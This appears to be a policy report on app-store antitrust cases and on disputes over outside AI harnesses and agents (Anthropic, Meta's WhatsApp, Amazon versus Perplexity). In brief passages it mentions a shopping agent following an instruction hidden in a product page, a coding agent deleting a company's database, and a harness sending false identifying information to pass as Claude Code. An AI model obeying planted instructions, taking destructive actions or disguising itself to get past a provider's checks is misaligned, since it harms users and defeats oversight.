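Epic proved that Apple's rules harmed competition. Apple had between 52 and 57 percent of the market for mobile game transactions and charged more than it could have in a competitive market. So Apple needed a justification, and the appeals court had to decide whether security counted as one.

Epic argued that security was a social goal, which judges should disregard just as the Supreme Court had disregarded the engineers' warnings about unsafe buildings. Judge Smith, writing for the majority in April 2023, disagreed. He reasoned that the engineers had agreed not to compete on price, while Apple was offering a product that differed from its competitors' in a way many buyers wanted. In surveys, 50 to 62 percent of iPhone users in most countries said that security and privacy were important in their decision to buy. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, had chosen an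 iPhone partly for that reason. People who cared more about low prices could buy an Android phone.

The argument that Apple's rules promote competition works only while a more open competitor exists. If Google adopted the same rules for Android, buyers would lose the choice that the argument depends on.

Epic then had to show that a substantially less restrictive system would be virtually as effective. It proposed notarization, which Apple uses on Macs. A developer can submit an app for a malware scan and then distribute it anywhere, and the Mac warns its user about any app that Apple hasn't scanned. The court considered this proposal with and without human review:

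- Without human review, notarization would miss the tricks that reviewers catch, so it wasn't virtually as effective.
- With human review, it clearly would be, because it would contain every security check in Apple's current system. Epic lost on this version because it hadn't explained how Apple would collect payment for developers' use of its technology.

The courts therefore let Apple keep its exclusive store largely because a question about licence fees went unanswered, and they rejected Epic's alternative to the payment rule for the same reason. The appeals court also remarked that the trial judge's conclusion about payment security was hard to reconcile with her own findings of fact.

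Critics thought the test was too hard on challengers. The American Antitrust Institute called it relatively onerous and pointed out that Epic had based its proposal on a system Apple already ran. The digital-rights group EFF (2022) had urged the court to give no weight to general security claims, partly because Apple applied its policies inconsistently. Judge Thomas, dissenting in part, would have sent the case back because the trial judge erred in defining the market. The majority held that judges must weigh harm against benefit even when no alternative works, but expected this to change the result only rarely.

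### Links, fees and contempt

Epic won one point under California law. Apple had barred apps from directing users to cheaper ways to pay, and in 2021 Gonzalez Rogers ordered the company to allow buttons and links to outside payment pages. Apple eventually allowed the links but charged up to 27 percent on purchases made through them, which left developers little reason to use them.

Apple also showed users a full-screen warning before they left the app. An employee recommended the phrase "external website" for the warning because it "sounds scary, so execs will love it". A warning can be a good alternative to a ban, but a company can also write one to protect its revenue.

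In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt, barred it from charging commission on outside purchases, and referred the matter to federal prosecutors (order reprinted in Apple's Supreme Court filing, Apple 2026). The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but thought a complete ban on commission went too far.

Apple's Supreme Court appeal of the App Store contempt finding concerns how courts enforce their orders, so it probably won't settle much about security. On 30 June 2026, the Court agreed to hear the appeal (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). Apple says a court shouldn't punish it for violating the "spirit" of an order (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*). Thirty-two states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft support Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's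 Supreme Court Appeal*). Oral argument is scheduled for 11 January 2027 (AppleInsider, 2026, *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit*).

### Why Google lost

Android was already more open than the iPhone, because users could install apps from outside Google's Play Store and phone makers could add their own stores. In December 2023 a jury still found that Google had broken the law. Mintz's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Jury Verdict Against and Remedies Imposed Upon Google* (2025) explains that the case was about monopolization, because Google had prevented developers from using other stores and payment systems.

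Part of the explanation is how each court defined the market. In the Apple case, Epic wanted the court to look only at the distribution of iPhone apps. To get that, Epic had to show that people don't generally know about Apple's restrictions when they buy the phone, and it had no evidence of this. After Apple removed Fortnite, iPhone players moved about 87 percent of their spending to other devices, which suggested that those devices were substitutes.

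The jury in the Google case accepted a market limited to Android. MLex's *Google loses in US Ninth Circuit as injunction decision affirmed* (2025) reports that the appeal judges rejected Google's argument that Apple's victory had already settled the question. According to iClarified, the judges called Apple's walled garden "markedly different" from Google's open distribution. Phone makers that use Android also can't switch to Apple's operating system, because Apple doesn't license it.

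The companies had also behaved differently. Apple applied its own rules to its own phones, while Google put pressure on other companies. According to an Ars Technica article quoted in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026), Google discouraged phone makers from promoting or preinstalling other stores and tried to hide what it was doing. The threat of malware doesn't easily explain secret efforts to keep a store off a phone, though it is a reason to check what the store sells.

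A jury decided the Google case and gave no reasons for its verdict, unlike Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who wrote 180 pages explaining her decision in the Apple case. Nobody can tell how much weight the jurors gave to Google's security evidence, so their verdict does not establish that outside stores are safe.

The two results create an awkward incentive for companies to keep their systems closed from the start. Google opened its system and lost because it undermined that openness, while Apple kept its system closed and could describe this as a feature that customers had chosen.

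### How the Google order handles security

Under Judge James Donato's October 2024 order, which lasts three years, Google must distribute rival stores through Play and let them offer Play's catalogue of apps. It also can't pay phone makers or developers to favour Play. Winston & Strawn, a law firm, notes that a three-person technical committee helps to resolve disputes, but the judge makes the final decision. Google may screen the stores and their apps for security, but it must prove that its requirements are strictly necessary and narrowly tailored.

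The Ninth Circuit upheld the order against Google on 31 July 2025. JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict against Google as Epic Games prevails* reports that the court kept Google's duties to share its catalogue and carry other stores, subject to reasonable security measures. In the Apple case, doubts about the alternative had counted against Epic. Once Google had lost, security became a limit on the remedy, and Google had to justify each precaution.

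CCPL (2025), a cybersecurity policy centre, warned the Supreme Court that criminals would probably exploit the shared catalogue and that links to unchecked websites would put users at risk. It also objected to an unaccountable committee making core security decisions. The worry about the catalogue is plausible, since a dishonest store could look trustworthy by listing genuine apps. But Google can refuse such a store if it can prove that the danger is real.

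In late 2025 Epic and Google proposed a settlement under which Google would not have had to carry rival stores. The court's expert, the economist Nancy Rose, doubted that it would help competitors catch up in time. The companies withdrew it in July 2026, and Google opened Play to rival stores in the United States on 22 July. Each store pays $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews, according to *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026). Stores must also block malware and provide a way to update and uninstall apps.

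Three weeks later, the judge gave Google a week to remove extra taps and warning screens that made rival stores harder to install, according to *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* (Stanciuc, 2026). He described the process as "anticompetitive friction" (Law360, *'Anticompetitive Friction'*). If Google has reviewed a store and accepted it into Play, a further warning adds little information and mostly discourages people from using the store.

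### The US government's case against Apple

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple in March 2024 over a wider set of restrictions, including limits on rival smartwatches, digital wallets and cloud gaming. The government says Apple has a monopoly in smartphones, with more than 65 percent of US sales by revenue. The government therefore doesn't need to persuade a court that iPhone apps are a separate market.

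The government calls privacy and security an "elastic shield" that Apple stretches or shrinks to suit its business. Its best example is that Apple kept its encrypted messaging service off Android phones, so for years Apple's own customers sent unencrypted texts to Android users. The government also points out that Apple takes billions of dollars a year to make Google the iPhone's default search engine, although more private ones exist. This inconsistency is a good reason to ask for evidence that Apple's other restrictions are necessary, though it doesn't prove that they are unnecessary.

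Apple denies that it has a monopoly. It says customers choose iPhones for their privacy, security and close integration, and that the lawsuit would let the government design people's technology. It also argues that the law doesn't require it to share its technology with competitors. In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the case, which moved it into discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. Judges assume the allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so Neals didn't evaluate Apple's security arguments.

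### Outside app stores in the EU

European lawmakers settled by statute what Epic had failed to win from Apple in court. Under Article 6(4) of the DMA, a gatekeeper must let users install apps and app stores from other companies. It may still protect the device and its operating system, but only with measures that it can justify as strictly necessary and proportionate. (A separate duty, Article 6(7), covers outside products' access to the phone's own functions.)

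Apple opened EU iPhones to other app stores in March 2024. Every app still has to pass notarization, which on iPhones includes human review. Reviewers look for malware and serious fraud and check that the app does what its developer says, but they don't apply all of the App Store's rules on content and business. The Ninth Circuit had thought a similar system would protect users about as well as the App Store.

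In February 2025, an independent store called AltStore PAL began offering a pornography app. Apple had notarized the app but said it was deeply concerned about the risk to users, especially children. Its complaint was about content, not malware. Parents might reasonably want to block such apps, and a setting on a child's phone could do that without restricting other people's phones.

Notarization can also block apps that aren't malware. In June 2024 Apple refused to notarize UTM SE, an app that lets an iPhone imitate an old computer, citing a rule against running downloaded code. Apple reversed its decision the next month.

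Apple also attached financial conditions. At first, a new store needed a €1 million letter of credit. Developers who accepted the new terms paid €0.50 for each user's first installation in a year, after the first million. A free app with three million users could cost its maker €1 million a year. In April 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Apple's terms breached Article 6(4) by discouraging developers from leaving the App Store. It made no such finding about notarization. Apple revised its fees, but the software company MacPaw closed its iPhone store in February 2026 and blamed Apple's complex and changing terms.

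### What the malware figures can show

Both sides cite figures on whether outside installation makes phones less safe. Many of them come from organisations with something to sell or defend.

| Finding | Who produced it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| In 2018, 0.08 percent of Android phones that used only Play had a harmful app, against 0.68 percent of those that installed apps from elsewhere | Google | Google runs Play and decides what counts as harmful, and the two groups of users differ |
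| Google found over 50 times more malware from internet downloads than on Play (2025) | Google | Google published the ratio in support of new restrictions, without the underlying rates |
| Android devices made up about 27 percent of infected devices on mobile networks in 2020, and iPhones under 2 percent | Nokia, which sells network security | These are shares of all infections, and there are many more Android phones |
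| Play supplied 87 percent of Android installations and 67 percent of unwanted ones in 2019, while other stores supplied 5.7 and 10.4 percent | Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, using data from the antivirus company NortonLifeLock | The data covers only the company's customers, and "unwanted" includes intrusive advertising |
| Nearly 2 percent of the 1,000 highest-earning App Store apps were scams in 2021 | The Washington Post | It had no unreviewed store to compare with |

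Installing Android apps from outside Google Play probably carries more risk, since all the comparisons show a difference in that direction, but its size is much less certain. In Google's 2018 figures, 68 in 10,000 phones that installed apps from outside Play had a harmful app, compared with 8 in 10,000 that used only Play. But people who install apps from elsewhere may also own older phones or look for pirated games, and some of them would get malware even with a single store. In the NortonLifeLock data, an installation from another store was a little over twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Play. Most unwanted apps still came from Play because most apps do.

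Comparing iPhones with Android phones is less informative because Android had a weaker sandbox and lacked Apple's system of app certification. Gonzalez Rogers therefore declined to attribute the difference in malware to distribution alone.

Apple also reports blocking billions of dollars in fraudulent transactions. That is evidence of a lot of attempted fraud, but it doesn't measure how much got through. The scams the Washington Post found had passed Apple's review, and the newspaper estimated that they cost customers $48 million.

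In the EU, the same phones now run apps from several stores, which should allow a better comparison, but the new stores are small and every app in them has passed notarization. Even a perfect safety record there would support only reviewed distribution outside the App Store, not unrestricted downloads from the internet.

### Android developer verification

Google is tightening control over apps from outside Play. Since 30 September 2026, it has required apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand to come from developers who have proved their identity to Google. The rule will start to expand worldwide in January 2027 and will later cover apps that people download directly, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026).

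This check is much lighter than Apple's human review. Its main benefit is that it could make bans last, because a criminal whose app Google removes would need a new identity document for each new account, not just a new name. Stolen or borrowed identities would weaken this effect.

Campaigners object to the power the programme gives Google. The Keep Android Open campaign says its requirements include a fee, a government ID, acceptance of Google's terms, proof of the developer's signing key and a list of all the developer's apps. A developer who writes software for dissidents may have good reason to stay anonymous. According to the campaign, F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, calls the programme an "existential threat".

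Google has made some concessions. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing a government ID. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps through Google's "advanced flow", so the campaign's claim that there is no opt-out is too strong. But Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, notes that this route deliberately adds friction, and Donato objected to such friction in the installation of rival stores.

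Google says registered apps already account for more than 99 percent of Android installations, so the change will probably affect few users noticeably. But the figure is weak evidence about safety. Popular apps make up most installations, and malware could be common among unregistered apps or come from registered developers. Google could settle this by publishing infection rates in the first four countries before and after September, alongside rates in similar countries where the rule hadn't started.

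### From apps to AI tools

Identity checks and the power to cancel access carry over to AI most easily. A model provider could give each registered tool developer a credential and revoke it if the developer's tool caused harm, without owning the tool or running the only store that sells it.

One-time review works poorly for coding agents. An app reviewer examines a finished program, which usually behaves the same way until the next update. A coding agent's behaviour depends on the model, the user's request and whatever text the agent reads during the task. The same harness can be harmless in one task and delete a company's database in the next, even if its maker hid nothing. Checking for excessive access doesn't help much either, because a coding agent has good reason to read files and run commands. Apple's rule against running downloaded code would rule out many such agents, since they are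 designed to write and run new code.

These differences are a reason to monitor AI tools continuously, and the provider of a hosted model is well placed to do so. Apple sees little of what an app does once it is on a phone, so it must rely mainly on the check before installation. A model provider receives requests throughout the task and can stop answering at any point, so it has less need than Apple to control which tools people install, except where the harm is visible only on the user's device.

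The legal argument also changes for AI, because while Apple's customers were buying protection for themselves, some of the worst AI misuse harms people who never bought the product.

Apple prevailed because Epic couldn't explain how Apple would collect its money if developers distributed reviewed apps elsewhere. A model provider already charges for each API request, whichever tool sent it. It would therefore also be unable to raise Apple's payment objection if a toolmaker proposed an outside harness with the same safety checks.

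## Blocking outside coding tools and AI agents

A model provider can charge for every API request, but many people pay a flat monthly subscription instead. That difference led to the best-known dispute over outside coding tools, which began in January 2026 when Anthropic stopped people from using Claude subscriptions in harnesses it hadn't made. The same month, Meta removed rival chatbots from WhatsApp. Amazon was already suing to keep a shopping agent from Perplexity, an AI search company, out of its store. All three companies gave technical or security reasons and had their own AI products to protect.

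### Claude subscriptions in outside harnesses

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that many developers preferred to Claude Code. VentureBeat reports that OpenCode used a subscriber's Claude login and attached false identifying information to its requests, so that Anthropic's servers treated them as coming from Claude Code. In January, Anthropic began rejecting these requests. Its automatic abuse filters also mistakenly banned some users' accounts, and Anthropic said it was reversing those bans.

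Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said unauthorised harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't properly diagnose. This concern is reasonable, because outside harnesses don't send Anthropic the telemetry that Claude Code does. Users who hit an error in such a harness also often blame the model.

Anthropic also had a financial reason to block outside tools. Its most expensive individual plan cost $200 a month, and one developer estimated that a month of heavy use could easily cost more than $1,000 through the API. Developers pointed out that Claude Code limited how fast people could use up their plan, while an outside harness could write and test code all night.

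But anyone could still use OpenCode by paying for the API. The difference in price explains why Anthropic blocked subscription access and not API access. Bugs and missing telemetry don't explain it, because OpenCode had the same bugs and sent Anthropic no more telemetry when it used the API. Anthropic had a separate reason to stop OpenCode from posing as Claude Code, which is that false labels make its records less reliable. A narrower rule would have required outside harnesses to identify themselves and let them run within the same usage limits as Claude Code.

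A developer who uses $1,000 worth of Claude a month pays $200 with Claude Code and $1,000 with OpenCode, so to compete, OpenCode would have to be worth $800 a month more to that person. This pricing is close to what Carlton and Waldman call a virtual tie. For someone who uses $15 worth a month, the API is cheaper than even the basic $20 plan, so the effect falls on heavy users, who are also the most likely to pay for a specialised tool.

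Toolmakers have little recourse against such a gap under American law. In *linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a company with no duty to supply its rivals doesn't have to set prices that let them profit. European law can treat the same pricing as an abuse, but only if the company is dominant.

OpenCode's team responded with its own $200 plan, which reportedly gave users access to Claude through a business API. It also said it would work with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans inside OpenCode.

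Anthropic changed its rules several times over the rest of the year:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | How a subscriber could pay for Claude in an outside harness |
|---|---|---|
| January | Blocked harnesses that posed as Claude Code | API |
| Before April | Revised its terms on subscription logins | API |
| 4 April | Excluded outside harnesses from subscription limits, starting with OpenClaw | API, or extra charges on top of the plan |
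| Mid-May | Announced a separate monthly credit, to start on 15 June | The credit, then API rates |
| 15 June | Paused the credit plan | Ordinary subscription limits |
| 7 October | Added monthly API credits to some plans | Subscription limits, API credits or both |

Under the revised terms, developers who build products on Claude were to use API keys and could not offer a Claude login or send requests through their users' subscriptions. Several tools had relied on this kind of login. According to Engineer's Codex, the revision caused an uproar, and Anthropic replied that nothing was changing.

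### From faults to capacity

By April Anthropic was giving a different reason. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said outside services were "really hard for us to do sustainably" because they made poor use of caching. One such service was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can instruct through chat apps such as Telegram and that can work for hours unattended. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) reports that some subscribers were using hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of Claude beyond what they paid.

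Caching lets a provider reuse text that its model has already processed. This matters a great deal for agents, because a harness sends the whole conversation so far with every request. If a task takes 50 requests and each adds 2,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads), the model has to process 2.55 million tokens without caching. With perfect caching, it processes only the 100,000 new tokens from scratch. Reused text still costs something, so the saving is less than 25-fold, but a harness that makes poor use of caching can cost far more to serve than one that uses it well.

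That is a good reason to limit inefficient harnesses, but not to exclude an outside harness that caches well or one that a subscriber uses for ten minutes a day. Anthropic could have counted uncached text more heavily against every subscriber's limits, whichever harness sent it. Subscribers could then have kept using outside harnesses, and would have reached their limits sooner if the harness cached poorly.

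Anthropic softened the change. Under the notice reproduced in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, people could keep using outside harnesses if they turned on extra charges. *Anthropic OpenClaw Billing Raises AI Cost Questions* adds that subscribers got a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and up to 30 percent off extra usage they paid for in advance.

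The plan announced in May came closer to a rule about capacity. It would have given subscribers a monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on their subscription tier, to spend at API rates on outside harnesses or on Claude Code's own automated mode, which runs without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic would therefore have charged for an overnight job the same way whether its own tool or a rival's was running it.

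People typing their own prompts would still have faced different rules depending on which program they used. Zed, which makes a code editor, explained that people using Claude Code through its editor would have had to spend the credit, while those using Anthropic's own command-line program would have drawn on the larger subscription allowance. Both groups might have asked the same questions and put the same load on Anthropic's servers. Theo Browne, a developer whose own product was affected, estimated that the plan would leave users who had to spend the credit with a twenty-fifth of their previous allowance.

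Anthropic dropped the billing change on the day it was due to start. *Anthropic Hits Pause on Claude Agent SDK Billing Change for Now* described the pause as probably temporary, but Anthropic had not revived the change by its next update in October. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said in June that use through outside apps still counted toward subscription limits. The October update said the same of the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, and Claude Code's automated mode. It also gave subscribers to the Max, Ultra and Team plans monthly API credits.

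The terms restrict toolmakers more than their users. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still forbids outside developers to offer a Claude login in their own apps or route requests through their users' plans. A company may include Claude Code in its product only if it leaves the program unmodified and each user signs in and pays separately. Anthropic also reserves the right to enforce these rules without notice. So a subscriber can use some outside tools on a Claude plan today, but a start-up would be unwise to build a business on that access.

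OpenAI took the opposite approach and gained customers. When Anthropic announced its May plan, OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*. Axios expected every provider to move away from unlimited use eventually, because an agent can send thousands of requests in a day, while a person sends perhaps hundreds. But three months after the offer, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, which a competitor had just bought.

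Some of Anthropic's other restrictions were openly commercial. In the same week as the OpenCode block, xAI staff lost access to Claude through Cursor. VentureBeat links this to a term that forbids customers from using Claude to build competing products. Such a term may be lawful, but evidence about faults or capacity can't justify it because it addresses neither.

### Chatbots on WhatsApp

Businesses use WhatsApp's business API to send order updates and answer customers' questions. Until January 2026, companies such as OpenAI, Perplexity and the smaller Luzia could also use it to offer their AI assistants as WhatsApp contacts. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to exclude businesses whose main product is a chatbot or AI assistant. TLT's *AI chatbots and competition law* explains that the ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to companies already on WhatsApp.

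Meta said it had never designed the API for chatbots used by the general public, according to AI CERTs. It also argued that the ban did little harm. A spokesperson said in Total Telecom's *Let third-party AI assistants access WhatsApp, EU tells Meta* that people can get AI assistants from app stores, websites and other places.

The ban left Meta AI as the only general assistant on WhatsApp. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy* notes that an airline could still use AI to answer its customers. This was allowed even if the airline's chatbot sent more messages than a small rival assistant would have. If the problem was load, the type of business was a poor measure of it. Meta could have limited the number of messages or charged heavy users for the capacity they needed.

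Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case that month but at first left Italy out. According to PPC Land's *EU accuses Meta of using fees to keep AI rivals off WhatsApp*, the Commission extended the case to Italy in April.

Meta let rival assistants return to WhatsApp on 4 March 2026 but charged them a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that competitors couldn't afford the fee, so the ban continued in practice, and that Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its changes. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, noted that Ribera gave no details about the fee, which makes it hard for outsiders to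 check whether competitors could afford it.

On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. The Commission rarely issues interim orders in competition cases, and its previous one was against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports that the Commission found "at first sight" that Meta dominates consumer messaging apps in Europe and abused that position by refusing access to something it had built for outsiders and already opened to them. The court's decision against Google over Android Auto had made such a claim easier to bring. Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* connected the two cases early, because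 Meta had created its business accounts for other companies to use. The API had also carried rival assistants before, which weakened Meta's technical argument.

Meta's reply is partly convincing on price. It said the Commission had decided that "some of the largest companies in the world" could use a paid product at no charge, while European businesses paid for it. If assistants do put a heavy load on the system, a fee based on the cost of that load would be fairer than a ban or free access. But Ribera answered that the order only returned Meta to terms it had chosen itself, and those terms are a sensible starting point while nobody outside Meta knows the true cost.

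The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's claim that technical pressures justified the exclusion. Meta said in June that it would appeal, and the main investigation is still open. An interim order requires only an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious harm, so the Commission could still accept a better-supported version of Meta's argument.

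### A shopping agent on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. If the user asks for batteries, the assistant takes screenshots of Amazon's pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to click. The user is logged in, so the assistant can reach their account and the checkout page.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow AI agents in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a distinctive user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Amazon tried to block the assistant by technical means and sent a legal demand. When neither worked, it sued in November 2025.

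Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when its Comet browser was shopping on someone's behalf, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Amazon later called the tool "uniquely reckless". The security risk is plausible, because an agent that reads product pages could follow an instruction that a dishonest seller has hidden in one, and buy the wrong item or expose a customer's address. A store that can't tell an agent from a person will also find it harder to recognise fraud.

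Agents could also disrupt the income Amazon earns from showing ads to human shoppers. According to Atkins (2026), *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable batteries skips the sponsored ones at the top of the page.

Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, though she thought the question was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy its copies of Amazon's data, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, before it took effect, and cancelled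 it on 4 August.

The appeal depended on the word "access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, because the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never do. The law applies to access by a person, so the assistant couldn't count as the intruder, however advanced it was. The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity break in. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

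Judge Milan Smith, who had also written the decision that let Apple keep its walled garden, added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". But the court based its ruling on how Comet connects to websites, and didn't decide whether Comet was safe or whether Amazon was trying to protect its advertising. A company that ran its agent's browser on its own servers would contact Amazon directly and might lose the same case, even if its agent were more careful with customers' accounts.

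Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues in the lower court (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges left open claims under contract and tort law and other federal statutes, so Rijo (2026) goes too far in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* by writing that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. Amazon also remains free to try better technical blocks.

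A narrower measure would start with the identifying label that Perplexity refused to use. Amazon could then watch labeled agents more closely, ask the customer to confirm each purchase, and suspend an agent that kept making mistakes. Perplexity's refusal was understandable because Amazon had already said it would block any agent it could identify. OpenCode's users were in a similar position. A company that excludes every outside tool that identifies itself encourages other tools to hide, which makes them harder to monitor. Amazon would have had a stronger case if it had first promised to admit agents that identified themselves and met published conditions.

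### Mixed motives and the fit of a rule

Each of these companies had at least one reason for its rule other than weakening a competitor. Carelessly built harnesses waste computing capacity, and shopping agents can make expensive mistakes. Each company also stood to gain when outside tools disappeared. An investigator may never find out which motive was the real one, because both would have led to the same rule and different people in a company can support it for different reasons.

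The answer may not matter much to the people the rule affects. A greedy company can adopt a rule that prevents serious harm, and a sincere one can adopt a rule that prevents hardly any. It is usually more useful to compare what the rule blocks with what causes the harm:

| Rule | Supposed problem | Harmless use that it blocks | Use with the same problem that it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's April change | Heavy use with poor caching | Ten minutes a day in an efficient outside harness | Wasteful automated jobs in Claude Code, up to the plan's limit |
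| Meta's ban | Load on the business API | A small assistant with few users | A large retailer's busy support chatbot |
| Amazon's ban on Comet | Mistakes and deception in customers' accounts | An agent that identifies itself and confirms each purchase | The same mistakes by Amazon's own agent |

Suppose 10,000 subscribers use outside harnesses, and 1,000 of them cause nearly all the extra load. A ban on outside harnesses affects all 10,000, while a limit on computing use affects only those 1,000 and anyone who causes the same problem through the provider's own tool. If the provider rejects the limit, it should be able to explain what the ban achieves that the limit doesn't. A good answer might be that it can't yet measure each user's load accurately, which would justify a ban until it can.

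No rule separates harmful uses from harmless ones perfectly, and a broad rule can be reasonable when the potential harm is grave. If one outside agent in a thousand might help somebody make a biological weapon, a provider could fairly block all of them until it could tell which ones were dangerous. The harms in these three disputes were mostly wasted capacity, software faults and bad purchases. Companies can correct or compensate for nearly all of these afterwards, so there was less justification for blocking so many harmless uses.

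A company's intent is still useful evidence. If a company privately describes its rule as a way to beat a rival, its own estimate of the danger deserves less trust, and it is more likely to stretch the rule later. Anthropic's stated reason changed from faults in January to capacity in April, which also invites suspicion, though OpenClaw's growth may have created a new problem.

### Proposals for neutrality duties

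Anthropic and Meta both changed their terms of access after other companies had built products on them, and outsiders could challenge the changes only afterwards. Some scholars want to set the terms in advance. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in 2023, draws on rules governments have long applied to railways, telephone networks and power companies. One rule makes the owner of an essential layer serve all customers on equal terms. A stricter one, structural separation, forbids the owner to compete with the customers it supplies. Separation would remove the owner's motive to favour its own tool, along with any safety benefits of owning one.

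Besanson and Celani propose a lighter set of three duties, which they call Neutral Inference. The duties would apply only to a provider whose model many products rely on and can't easily replace, that competes with those products, and that can give them worse service without changing its prices.

An equal-service rule would bar the provider from giving its own tools materially better service than it gives comparable outside customers. An auditor would repeatedly measure delays, errors and refused requests, comparing customers in the same region who pay for the same level of service. The provider would have to explain any gap of more than about 15 percent that lasted for a week. If the slowest 5 percent of requests took at least 8 seconds in the provider's own tool and at least 9.5 seconds in a rival's, the auditor would flag the gap of about 19 percent. The auditor wouldn't flag a rival's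 time of 9 seconds, a gap of 12.5 percent, so a provider could keep its rivals slightly slower for years.

When a model chooses among outside tools or services, the provider would keep a routing record of which ones were eligible, which one the model chose, and whether a business deal influenced the choice. These records would matter most for agents that shop. If a future assistant sent most of its users to a store that paid for the traffic, an auditor could see it.

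**Fair terms.** Similar buyers would get similar terms, with a quick way to settle disputes. This is the standard industries use for essential patents, which owners license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

Regulators would enforce these duties through regular audits and temporary orders, and would base fines on the provider's revenue from running its models.

The proposal lets providers act on safety risks, although it has no separate exception for preventing abuse. It requires equal service only after the auditor has allowed for "objective cost and risk drivers", so a provider with evidence of the risk could slow down or refuse a harness that abusers favour. The wording needs to be tighter, because "risk" could cover almost anything a provider dislikes about a competitor. Requiring the provider to publish its risk criteria in advance and apply them to its own tool would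 help.

Neutral Inference would have had little effect on two of the three disputes. WhatsApp is a messaging service and Amazon is a store, so neither was controlling access to a model. The duty of fair terms could have applied to Anthropic, since subscribers paid very different amounts for the same computing work depending on the harness they chose. But Anthropic has strong competitors, and OpenCode's users could switch to OpenAI within days, so a regulator might well decide that Anthropic didn't meet the conditions.

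### The case against

The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposed the California bill on platforms that favour their own products, is sceptical of duties like these. In its view, authorities should act against companies that have harmed competition, and banning favourable treatment in advance will prevent many improvements to stop a few abuses.

Such a rule could discourage improvements like caching. Besanson and Celani accept that a provider's own tool may be faster for legitimate reasons, such as sharing a cache with the model or running in the same data centre. They would have auditors separate these advantages from deliberate neglect of rivals, which is difficult because the provider designs the cache. If the provider has to justify every advantage that rivals can't match, it may stop looking for new ones.

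Requiring equal terms for outside tools can also raise prices for people who never use one. Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $200 a month. Ninety of them cost the provider $100 each, and ten run agents that cost it $1,000 each, so the provider takes in $20,000 and spends $19,000. If it has to admit every agent at the same flat price and 30 of the 100 subscribers become heavy users, its costs rise to $37,000. To cover them, it has to charge everyone $370 or abandon the flat rate. Light users therefore benefit from Anthropic's ability to block some of that traffic.

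This argument works against a duty to offer every tool unlimited use at one price, but Besanson and Celani's duties don't require that. A provider could limit the computing work included in each plan and count use of outside tools and its own tools equally against that limit. The 70 light users would keep their price, and the 30 heavy ones would pay for what they used.

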